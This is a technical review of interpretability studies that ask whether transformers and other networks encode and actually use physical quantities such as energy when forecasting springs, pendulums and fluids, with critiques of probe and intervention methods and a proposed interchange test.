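The depth profiles in the KAIST study show the 30 coordinates with the highest correlations. With a group size of 1, these 30 appear in only about 1.2% of the pairs used to compute the Theil–Sen median. The slope therefore describes a weak trend across thousands of coordinates, most of them with low correlations, and gives very little information about the 30 in the profile.

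Dropping the groups with the highest attribution makes this worse, because the forecast appears most sensitive to those groups. The researchers drop them to limit the influence of extreme values, but the Theil–Sen method already does that. They also plot the slopes with all groups included, though they don't describe in the text what changes.

Dropping a tenth of the groups removes about 19% of the pairs. Even if those pairs had the highest slopes, the new median would be at about the 40th percentile of the original slopes. So the exclusion can't turn a strong positive trend into a strong negative one, but it could matter in blocks where the slope is close to zero.

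#### Single coordinates may miss the representation

The analysis treats coordinates one at a time, so its results, like the correlations, depend on the model's axes. Joseph and colleagues found that video encoders distribute their representation of motion across many dimensions. If Qwen3 represents energy the same way, the ranking could miss most of that representation.

A linear probe can avoid this problem. Its weights define a direction in the residual stream, and researchers can calculate how quickly S changes as the whole vector moves in that direction. Unlike the sum of separate absolute values, this calculation lets opposite effects cancel.

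#### Sensitivity is not the same as using the value

A high attribution means that the coordinate affects the probability of the digits the model wrote, but not necessarily that raising the internal energy changes the forecast as a higher energy should. For example, when the mass on the spring is at 0.433 m and moving inwards with an energy of 1 joule, it reaches 0.250 m at the next step. With the same position and direction but an energy of 4 joules, it would reach −0.076 m. If a model uses energy to forecast this motion, raising its internal value from 1 to 4 joules should move the forecast from about 0.250 m to about −0.076 m. The slopes are compatible with such an effect, but also with a change that only makes the digits less certain.

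### Four criteria for saying that a model uses a method

Kantamneni and colleagues had already set out a more complete series of tests in 2024. The researchers ask whether a transformer uses a particular method of calculation, and look for the method's intermediate, a number the method must calculate on the way from its inputs to its output.

The tests were developed on a simple task. Each sequence contains pairs of numbers x and y, where y = wx, and ends with a new x, for which the transformer has to predict y. The factor w is between −0.75 and 0.75 and stays the same within a sequence, so the model could calculate w from the earlier pairs. The task resembles the frictionless spring, whose acceleration is −k/m times its position.

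A model can predict accurately without calculating w. It could divide the new x by an old one, then multiply the old y by the result. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show which method the model uses.

The researchers trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and vectors of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 coordinates. Each had a single attention head and no layer normalization, the step that rescales vectors in most transformers. They proposed four criteria:

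1. The hidden states should encode the intermediate.
2. Models that encode it better should predict better.
3. The intermediate should explain almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate inside the model should change the output in the way the method predicts.

For the first criterion, larger models usually encoded w linearly, while smaller ones often didn't encode it at all. Using the Taylor probe, the researchers found that a few models seemed to encode its square. For the second, the more accurate models generally had better encodings. In the best models, the encoding and the predictions improved together as the sequence supplied more pairs.

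For the third criterion, the researchers reverse the usual probe. They predict the hidden state from w and w² and measure how much of its variance these explain. They call this weak causal evidence, reasoning that a model would be unlikely to devote a hidden state to a number it doesn't use. The evidence is only correlational, however, because the test changes nothing in the model. The criterion would be very hard to meet in Qwen3, where the same vector has to encode digits, delimiters, positions and the task description as well as any energy.

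In the fourth test, the researchers used the reverse probe to generate the hidden state that corresponds to w = 0.5, put that state into the model and divided the predicted y by x. If the intervention works, the result is 0.5 for every sequence.

| Result of the intervention | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Worked | 4 |
| Partly worked, with a linear encoding | 3 |
| Partly worked, with a nonlinear encoding | 2 |
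| Failed | 16 |

In the models with a quadratic encoding, the outputs implied values of both 0.5 and −0.5. This mistake would be expected if the hidden state contained w², because the two values have the same square.

The intervention succeeded completely in only four of 25 models, and many of the other 21 must encode w well. But a failure doesn't prove that a model ignores w. The replacement contains only what w and w² can predict, so it may remove something else that the model needs. The successes are easier to interpret, since random damage would be unlikely to make the output follow a chosen value of w.

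### How small transformers forecast a spring

The researchers then trained transformers of the same 25 sizes on frictionless springs. Each of the 5,000 training series has 65 steps and its own frequency, time step, starting position and starting velocity. The models receive the position and velocity at every step and predict the next pair. They also forecast well at frequencies outside the training range.

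The study compares three standard numerical methods. All of them use a matrix A, which converts the current position and velocity into their rates of change:

A = [0, 1; −ω², 0]

Here ω is the angular frequency, and a semicolon separates the rows. For a time step Δt, the methods work as follows.

- A linear multistep method combines several earlier states and their rates of change. Its intermediate is AΔt.
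- A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds corrections with higher and higher powers of AΔt. The researchers look for the third power.
- The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by one matrix, written e^(AΔt), which gives the next state exactly.

For the spring used throughout, ω is 2 radians per second and a step lasts 0.262 seconds. The exponential matrix is:

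[0.866, 0.250; −1.000, 0.866]

At a position of 0.433 m and a velocity of −0.500 m/s, it gives:

next position = 0.866 × 0.433 + 0.250 × (−0.500) = 0.250 m

next velocity = −1.000 × 0.433 + 0.866 × (−0.500) = −0.866 m/s

Both match the spring's true motion. A third-order Taylor expansion gives a position of 0.249 m, which is nearly as good. But the training data include steps as long as a full oscillation. For a step of half an oscillation, the exponential, which is exact, multiplies the starting position by −1, while the third-order expansion multiplies it by −3.93. A model that had to handle all the series accurately would therefore do better with the exponential.

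#### Evidence for the matrix exponential

The table gives the study's summary scores for springs without friction. The figures in parentheses are for underdamped springs, which keep swinging as they slow down. For encoding and variance explained, the table gives the highest value among the models.

| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the intermediate | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
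| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Variance of a hidden state explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| Share of models with a successful intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the last row, the researchers replaced a hidden state with one generated from the intermediate alone. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still forecast better than guessing the average, compared with 11 for each of the other methods. Guessing the average is a weak baseline, but the matrix exponential also gave the lowest errors, by about a factor of ten.

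They then changed the time step used to calculate the intermediate and checked whether the model made forecasts as if the data had the new time step. The matrix exponential again worked best in the two models they show, even though they chose one of those models because it gave the other two methods their best reverse-probe scores. Changing the frequency gave similar results. Time step and frequency are continuous, so continuity alone doesn't necessarily prevent researchers from steering a model, although a vector of at most 32 coordinates is much easier to control than one with 5,120.

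The other two methods also have fairly high scores for encoding and variance explained, which could mean that the models use all three. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and measured the same two scores. The other methods' scores were close to those from the real models, because the exponential is a sum of powers of AΔt and the three intermediates are therefore mathematically related. This is a good control because it measures how well a probe can recover intermediates from a system that doesn't use them.

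The researchers conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, but might combine it with another method. They didn't test the rule from the spring example, 1.732 × current position − previous position. Its multiplier is twice the 0.866 that appears in the exponential matrix, so a model that used this rule would also encode part of the matrix. Every accurate model must also behave as if it multiplied by this matrix, because the exponential gives the correct answer for any single step. The interventions matter because they test for more than that behaviour.

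The study didn't probe for energy, but none of the three methods requires it. Good evidence that a transformer uses a physical method therefore doesn't show that it uses energy.

#### Weaker results with friction

All three methods do worse on damped springs. Even together, their intermediates explain less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states, and the summary gives no intervention results. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may use a method they didn't consider, that the models may need less precision as the motion dies away, or that the matrices may be harder to encode because they contain more numbers that vary. The damped data also use shorter time steps, for which approximate methods are more accurate.

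One result still suggests that the models learn something general. A transformer trained only on underdamped springs could forecast overdamped ones, which return to rest without oscillating. The formulas for the two motions look different, but the same numerical methods work for both.

### What has followed

The oscillator study is an early result on tiny models and noiseless data. In the later paper *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) examined what a transformer with one layer and one attention head can represent. Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the head takes a weighted average of past values. The rule that predicts the next position from the previous two needs a negative weight. For example, after positions of 0.500 and 0.433 m, the next is 0.250 m, which no average of the two can produce. Duthé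 and colleagues find that attention alone smooths the motion too much in such cases.

Duthé and colleagues cite the oscillator study by Kantamneni and colleagues as showing this limitation, but that study found evidence for the matrix exponential. The two results don't conflict. Kantamneni and colleagues supplied the velocities, so once their models had inferred the matrix, they could forecast from the latest state. Duthé and colleagues find that in nonlinear systems where some variables are hidden, attention instead combines past observations to reconstruct the missing part of the state, and the feed-forward step then makes the forecast.

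*LAWFUL* (2026) still uses a known physical law as the standard for judging a model's internal computation. Work on larger models has concentrated on interventions, such as Fear and colleagues' steering of Walrus. Joseph and colleagues contrast the simple directions in Walrus with the distributed representations in their video models, and suggest that the training data and objective determine which form a model learns. In a model with a distributed representation, researchers may need to change many directions together to test the fourth criterion fairly.

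## Swapping the quantity's value inside the model

An interchange intervention tests directly whether a model uses energy in its forecasts. Researchers replace the model's internal energy value with the value from another input and check whether the forecast changes to match. Liao and Cao apply this test to networks that forecast physical systems and conclude in their preprint that these networks often encode the energy without using it. Several of their results are harder to interpret than the preprint suggests.

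### How the interchange test works

The test needs a trained network with frozen weights, many states of the system, and the true energy E of each state. Here h(s) is the hidden activation for state s.

1. Fit a ridge probe for energy at the layer where energy is easiest to decode. Divide its weights w by their length to get a direction u of length 1:

   u = w / |w|

2. Pick a target state s and a donor state s′ at random. Replace the target's component along u with the donor's:

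   h_new = h(s) + u × (u · h(s′) − u · h(s))

   If the target's component is 1.2 and the donor's is 3.0, this adds 1.8u. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same.

3. Run the rest of the network once from h(s) and once from h_new. Reduce each output to a single number g, and record two differences:

   Δg = g after the swap − g before the swap

   ΔE = E(s′) − E(s)

4. Repeat this for many pairs and calculate the correlation τ between Δg and ΔE, along with the slope of Δg against ΔE. If the output follows the donor's energy, τ is close to 1.

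5. Repeat everything with a random direction, then with the direction from a probe trained on shuffled energies. Both should give a τ of about zero.

Liao and Cao run the network for only one time step, so that errors from a long forecast don't build up and obscure the effect of the swap.

They use two versions of g. One comes from the network's own forecast. The other comes from a head, a small additional network they train to output the conserved quantity, or something equivalent to it, from the same frozen activations.

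### Results for the pendulum and other systems

The main example is a feed-forward network that predicts a pendulum's next angle and angular velocity from the current ones. A linear probe recovers the energy with an R² of 1.00. Swapping the energy component gives a τ of −0.01 and a slope of 0.0000 for the forecast. The second readout predicts the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle it reaches, which depends only on its energy. For this readout, the swap gives a τ of +0.97 and a slope 25 times that for a random direction.

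The table also includes a GRU, which processes its input one step at a time, and a small transformer, both trained on the pendulum. These networks read a window of history instead of a single state. In the LC circuit, energy moves back and forth between a coil and the capacitor connected to it.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, forecast | τ, trained readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, feed-forward | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
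| Pendulum, GRU | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| LC circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Orbiting body | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Orbiting body | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |

The wave row is misleading because its R² of 0.99 comes from the network trained on the conserved quantity. A linear probe could barely read the energy from the forecasting network, so the wave result doesn't show that a forecaster can clearly encode the energy and not use it.

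### The trained readout is almost bound to respond

Liao and Cao argue that the same activations become important once the objective rewards energy. But a head trained to output the energy has to depend on the energy in the activations. If the head is linear and has the same weights as the probe, a τ of 1 follows from the algebra:

Δg = w · h_new − w · h(s) = w · h(s′) − w · h(s) ≈ ΔE

A nonlinear head won't necessarily respond to the swap, since it may read the energy from other directions. The LC circuit's τ of only +0.31 shows that the result can vary. The second readout is still a useful positive control because it shows that the swap changes the energy value enough for a suitable readout to detect. It doesn't show that the forecasting network would use energy under a different objective, since the new objective trains only the head.

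### Why a τ of zero doesn't rule out use

#### Opposite effects can cancel

The effect of higher energy on a forecast depends on which way the system is moving. In the spring example, raising the energy from 1 to 4 joules changes the mass's next position by −0.326 m when it is at 0.433 m and moving inwards, and by +0.326 m when it is at −0.433 m and moving inwards.

A model that used energy perfectly would make both changes, but the change in position averages to zero over the two cases. τ would also be zero over a symmetric set of states.

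Liao and Cao describe the forecast readout as the prediction projected onto "the invariant-sensitive output coordinate". If this is a single coordinate, such as the angular velocity, the pendulum result could come from this cancellation. They also state that the swap changes the forecast no more than a random swap does, which would be stronger evidence. But τ and the slope both keep the sign of the change, so neither measures its size. A better test would be to calculate how each forecast should change given the donor's energy and compare that with the actual change.

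#### One direction may miss other copies

A network may hold the energy in several places. Suppose one coordinate holds it with a noise variance of 0.01 and another with a noise variance of 1. An ordinary regression gives the first coordinate 100 times the weight of the second. Swapping along the direction of the regression weights replaces almost all of the first copy but changes the second by only about 1% of the energy difference. If later layers use only the second copy, the forecast hardly changes.

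Liao and Cao acknowledge this problem, and one of their experiments suggests how serious it is. They varied the number of hidden units in the pendulum network and measured τ for the head trained on the conserved quantity.

| Hidden units | Probe R² | τ, trained readout |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | +0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | +0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | +0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | +0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | +0.19 |

With 64 units, τ is only 0.19, even though the head's task is to output the quantity. A similarly low τ for a forecast would therefore be weak evidence that the network does not use energy, especially in a model with far more coordinates, such as Qwen3-14B. τ also depends on how it is estimated. For the main pendulum readout, a more conservative version of the test gives +0.17 instead of +0.97.

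For the pendulum forecast, swapping subspaces of five and 16 dimensions still gave about the same slopes as swapping random subspaces. This makes missed copies a less likely explanation for that network, but a slope can't rule out cancellation.

#### Energy is redundant when the full state is known

A pendulum's next state depends only on its current angle and angular velocity, and the feed-forward network receives both. Energy is a function of these two numbers, so calculating it would add nothing to the forecast. Liao and Cao call this the worst case for finding a conserved quantity that a model uses.

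Qwen3 in the KAIST study is in a different situation, because it would have to infer speeds from rounded positions. Since the energy stays constant throughout the run, a model could estimate it from the whole history and use it to calculate the current speed:

speed = √(2 × (E − V) / m)

Energy could be useful to such a model even if it is redundant for a network that receives velocities. The GRU and the transformer are a closer comparison because they take a history as input, but energy is redundant for them too if that history includes velocities.

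### Linear momentum and an impossible correlation

Liao and Cao propose a rule for predicting when a swap will affect the forecast. If the quantity is a weighted sum of the outputs, as linear momentum is of velocities, the swap changes the forecast for purely algebraic reasons. If the quantity is nonlinear and has no linear relationship with the outputs across the data, the swap should have no effect. Opposite changes cancel in these same cases, so the rule would predict a τ of zero whether or not the model used energy.

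Their main test of the rule concerns the total momentum P of two masses joined by a spring. They report a τ of −1.02 for the ordinary forecast and +0.60 for a head trained to output asinh(P), a nonlinear function of momentum. They attribute the change in sign to the changed output formula.

A correlation can't be below −1, so the reported −1.02 may be a slope. If it is, comparing it with a correlation of +0.60 isn't meaningful. Elsewhere, the appendix gives −0.69 for the same quantity. The negative sign is also odd, because a higher total momentum should raise the predicted velocities on average. Since the second head was trained to output a function of P, it was likely to respond for the same reason as the energy heads.

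### The fluid model Poseidon-B

Liao and Cao also tested Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained on simulated fluids and similar systems. Using 512 fluid-flow trajectories, they decoded kinetic energy from the bottleneck, the deepest level of the encoder, with an R² of 0.92. Swapping the energy there gave a τ of +0.06 for the model's own forecast and +0.85 for a head trained to output the kinetic energy.

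They then compared two depths, using artificial flow fields instead of simulated trajectories. Besides kinetic energy, they tested a linear quantity, the horizontal velocity summed over the whole flow.

| Depth | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Kinetic energy | 0.850 | +0.06 |
| Bottleneck | Total horizontal velocity | 0.998 | +0.06 |
| Decoder, near the output | Kinetic energy | 0.936 | −0.04 |
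| Decoder, near the output | Total horizontal velocity | 1.000 | +0.36 |

Only the linear quantity near the output has a sizeable effect. Their explanation is that the nonlinear decoder separates the bottleneck from the output, so a linear quantity stored at the bottleneck no longer affects the forecast directly.

Another possible explanation is that the decoder still gets the original energy through connections that bypass the bottleneck. Poseidon-B is a U-Net, so it has connections that carry information directly from the encoder to the decoder, and a swap at the bottleneck leaves that information unchanged. Swapping the component in these connections as well would test this explanation.

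The decoder's reported slope for total velocity is about 800 times its slope for kinetic energy, but the two quantities have different units, so the ratio depends on their scales. The τ values of +0.36 and −0.04 are a fairer comparison.

### Predicting failure on new data

The preprint's most practical claim is that the interchange test predicts which models will fail on unfamiliar data. Liao and Cao trained 12 models on a task with a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A probe decoded the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00 in all 12, so the probe's accuracy couldn't distinguish the models.

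For each model, they calculated a "deployment gap":

gap = τ for the trained readout − τ for the model's own output

Models that relied on the shortcut had a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14 on new data. The others had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across the 12 models, the gap and the accuracy correlated at +0.97.

This correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between two groups of six. Any measure that separates the groups would have a similar correlation, even if it couldn't predict differences within them. A set of models that rely on the shortcut to varying degrees would be a better test.

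Liao and Cao also interpret the gap inconsistently. They tell other researchers that a large gap means a model represents a quantity but doesn't use it, which follows from the formula. In this experiment, they treat a large gap as a sign that the model does use it. The two interpretations could be compatible if the gap here compares something else, such as the relevant quantity and the shortcut, but the preprint doesn't define it separately and hardly describes the task. The experiment does show that models with equally decodable quantities can perform very differently, but it is weak evidence that the interchange test can predict the difference.

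### Steering motion in video models

Swapping a quantity's value in a video encoder may require changing dozens of dimensions. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of a rolling ball inside V-JEPA 2 Large, at layer 8 of 24. They first trained a probe for the sine and cosine of the direction, removed the dimensions it used, and repeated this on what remained until new probes could no longer decode the direction. Around the depth at which direction becomes easy to decode, they had to remove roughly 40 to 50 dimensions.

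They then changed the activations within these dimensions so that every probe would read 90°, and left the rest of each vector unchanged. To check the result, they trained another probe on separate videos. Before steering, its readings were on average 82.9° away from the target. Steering with one to five probes left an error above 50°, while 20 probes, which cover 40 dimensions, reduced it to 11.9°. An interchange test that changes only one direction could easily miss a quantity spread across many dimensions.

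But the separate probe reads the steered activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them. If the 40 dimensions contain nearly everything a linear probe can read about direction, replacing their contents will change what any good probe reads. Researchers could give the steered activations to V-JEPA 2's own predictor and test whether it predicts a ball moving in the new direction.

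Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches at nearby times in the layers around the jump. The R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying photographs only fell from 33.7% to 33.1%. Local attention therefore helps make direction readable. Again, the evidence comes from probes, not the model's predictions.

#### Steering a yes-or-no concept

Alam steered VideoMAE-base between "possible" and "impossible" using a single direction, the weight vector of a probe at layer 5, scaled to length 1. Adding five times this vector raised the probe's average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.0, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to about zero.

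The same probe supplied the vector and measured the effect, so moving far enough along the vector at layer 5 must change the score. Alam also added the vector at other layers. This changed the classification of 25% of the videos at layers 0 to 5 and of none at later layers. Alam concludes that the effect is localized at layer 5 and earlier, but a change after layer 5 can't affect a measurement at layer 5, so the sudden drop isn't evidence about the model.

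The results for layers 0 to 4 are more informative, because the change has to pass through other layers before it reaches the probe. But the probe already classified about 75% of the test videos as impossible, so a disturbance that made it classify every video as impossible would also give 25%. Alam doesn't report the effect of a random vector of the same length, which would show whether the direction matters.

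### Correcting a learned energy during a forecast

Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, measured how an intervention changes the forecasts of DreamerV3, a network that learns to predict future video frames. DreamerV3 is a recurrent network, not a transformer, and updates a single internal state from one frame to the next. Bao trained three copies on videos of a frictionless pendulum without any physical labels.

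#### Finding the quantity without labels

Bao reduced the internal state to 12 numbers, written z, and searched polynomials of z for one that stays constant within each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The main score was:

ratio = average variance within a trajectory / total variance

A perfectly conserved quantity has a ratio of zero. Many polynomials can score well because any function of a conserved quantity is also conserved. Bao chose among the best candidates by checking which one fitted the model's movement from state to state as energy does in Hamiltonian mechanics.

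The search never used the true energy, but the result correlated with it at 0.967 to 0.975 in the three trained models. In six untrained models, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. So a high correlation is possible without training, although training made it much more consistent.

As another control, Bao trained three models on a pendulum with friction, which has no comparable conserved quantity. The correlation with energy was below 0.1, and the polynomial varied about 2,400 times as much within a trajectory. The search therefore doesn't produce a conserved quantity from every trained model.

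#### Holding the quantity constant

When the frictionless models forecast without seeing new frames, the learned quantity C drifts away from its starting value C₀. Bao pushed it back after every step:

z_new = z − α × (C(z) − C₀) × gradient of C / |gradient of C|²

The number α sets the strength of the correction. For small changes, an α of 0.4 removes about 40% of the current drift. Bao measured the pixel error over 50 forecast steps and compared the correction with 20 random polynomials, each tested on all three models.

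| Quantity held constant, at α = 0.4 | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|
| Learned quantity, three frictionless models | −2.9%, −3.3% and −3.5% |
| Random polynomials, frictionless models | +53.9% (median) |
| Learned quantity, models with friction | +0.5% |

The improvement is small but appears in all three frictionless models. In two of them, none of the 20 random polynomials did better across the range of strengths, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05, for each model. In the third, three random ones did better, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao has no explanation for this difference.

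The random polynomials are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. A random polynomial doesn't stay constant as a real pendulum moves, so forcing the model to keep it constant pushes the model away from the correct motion. Random changes of the same size as the energy correction would be a useful second baseline. Bao fitted C and tested the correction on the same 52 trajectories, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

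Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that DreamerV3 uses energy to make its forecasts. Suppose a network forecasts the position of a mass on a spring from its previous two positions, but enlarges the swing by 1% at every step, so that it is 64% too large after 50 steps. Resetting the energy would improve the forecast, although the network never uses energy. Bao's result supports the narrower conclusion that the model learns a quantity close to energy, fails to keep it constant in long forecasts, and makes slightly larger errors as a result.

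### Why energy is harder to steer than a yes-or-no concept

Researchers can steer a yes-or-no concept by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, then adding the difference to the model's activations on a new input. A wide range of steering strengths may work, because the output only has to switch from one answer to the other. Fear and colleagues' vortex experiment steered a concept of this kind, and it is strong evidence of control because vortices appeared in the model's output.

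Changing the energy from 1 to 4 joules is more demanding in several ways.

- The size of the change has to be right. A forecast that merely becomes different, or looks more energetic, doesn't show that the internal value is now 4 joules.
- The values may not lie along a straight line. If a model stores the amplitude of the spring example, 1 joule corresponds to 0.5 m and 4 joules to 1 m. Halfway between these activations is 0.75 m, or 2.25 joules instead of 2.5. Motion direction is an extreme case because it is circular: halfway between opposite directions is the centre of the circle, which represents no direction at all.
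- Energy is tied to position and speed. If the swap changes the energy but other parts of the activations still hold the old speed, later blocks receive contradictory values.

Song and colleagues chose gradients over steering partly because physical quantities are continuous, but other researchers have steered continuous quantities in language models. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) fitted directions for six numeric properties, using 1,000 well-known entities for each, and tested them on 100 others. In one example, the researchers asked Llama 2 13B for the population of Zittau, Germany. Moving the activation along the population direction changed the number in the answer.

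Population is easier to test than energy because the model outputs it directly, so a higher internal value should produce a higher number. A forecast contains positions instead of energy, so researchers have to calculate what each position should be after the swap.

### An interchange test for energy in a language model

No published study appears to have run an interchange test for energy in a language model. The following design would avoid most of the problems above. It uses a single mass on a spring attached to a wall, with the same mass, stiffness and number scaling in every run, so that the prompt determines the energy.

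1. **Fit the energy directions.** Record the residual stream at the delimiter before each position, at every block. Fit one or more energy directions on some trajectories and check them on others.

2. **Swap the whole vector first.** *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls this whole-state patching. If replacing the entire vector doesn't change the forecast, a smaller swap at the same place can't show whether the model uses energy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a similar check on language models. Swaps in early layers never produced the other input's answer, while those at the best layer recovered 96% to 104% of the models' normal accuracy.

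3. **Swap only the energy.** For several perpendicular directions, collected as the columns of a matrix P, the formula is:

   h_new = h(s) + P Pᵀ (h(s′) − h(s))

The prompt still shows the original motion, so the model could recalculate the original energy from it at later tokens. Since energy is constant within a run, researchers can also insert the same donor energy at many earlier delimiters.

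4. **Calculate the expected forecast for each pair.** Keep the target's position and direction of motion, and use the donor's energy to work out the new speed. Leave out pairs in which the donor's energy is lower than the target's potential energy, because no speed would fit.

5. **Compare the actual changes with the expected ones.** Fit a line with the expected change on the horizontal axis. A slope of 1 means that the forecast follows the new energy, and a slope of 0 means that the swap has no systematic effect. Because the expected change has a sign, opposite changes no longer cancel.

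6. **Repeat the test with controls.** Use random directions, scaled so that they change the activations by the same amount, and directions from probes trained on energies shuffled between trajectories.

Some pairs can also distinguish energy from speed. Suppose the target is at 0.433 m, moving inwards at 0.5 m/s with an energy of 1 joule. The donor is at 0.75 m and moves inwards at the same speed, so its energy is 2.5 joules. With time steps of one twelfth of a swing, the target's next position should depend on what the swap transfers:

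| What the swap transfers | Expected next position |
|---|---|
| Speed only | 0.250 m (unchanged) |
| Energy only | 0.044 m |
| Position and velocity | 0.525 m |

If the forecasts move to about 0.044 m in this example, and to the corresponding values in many others, that would be good evidence that the model uses energy. If they don't move, the model may be using a rule that doesn't need energy, such as the one that combines the previous two positions, or the swap may have missed some copies of the energy value. Swapping the value of the previous position in the same way would help tell these explanations apart.
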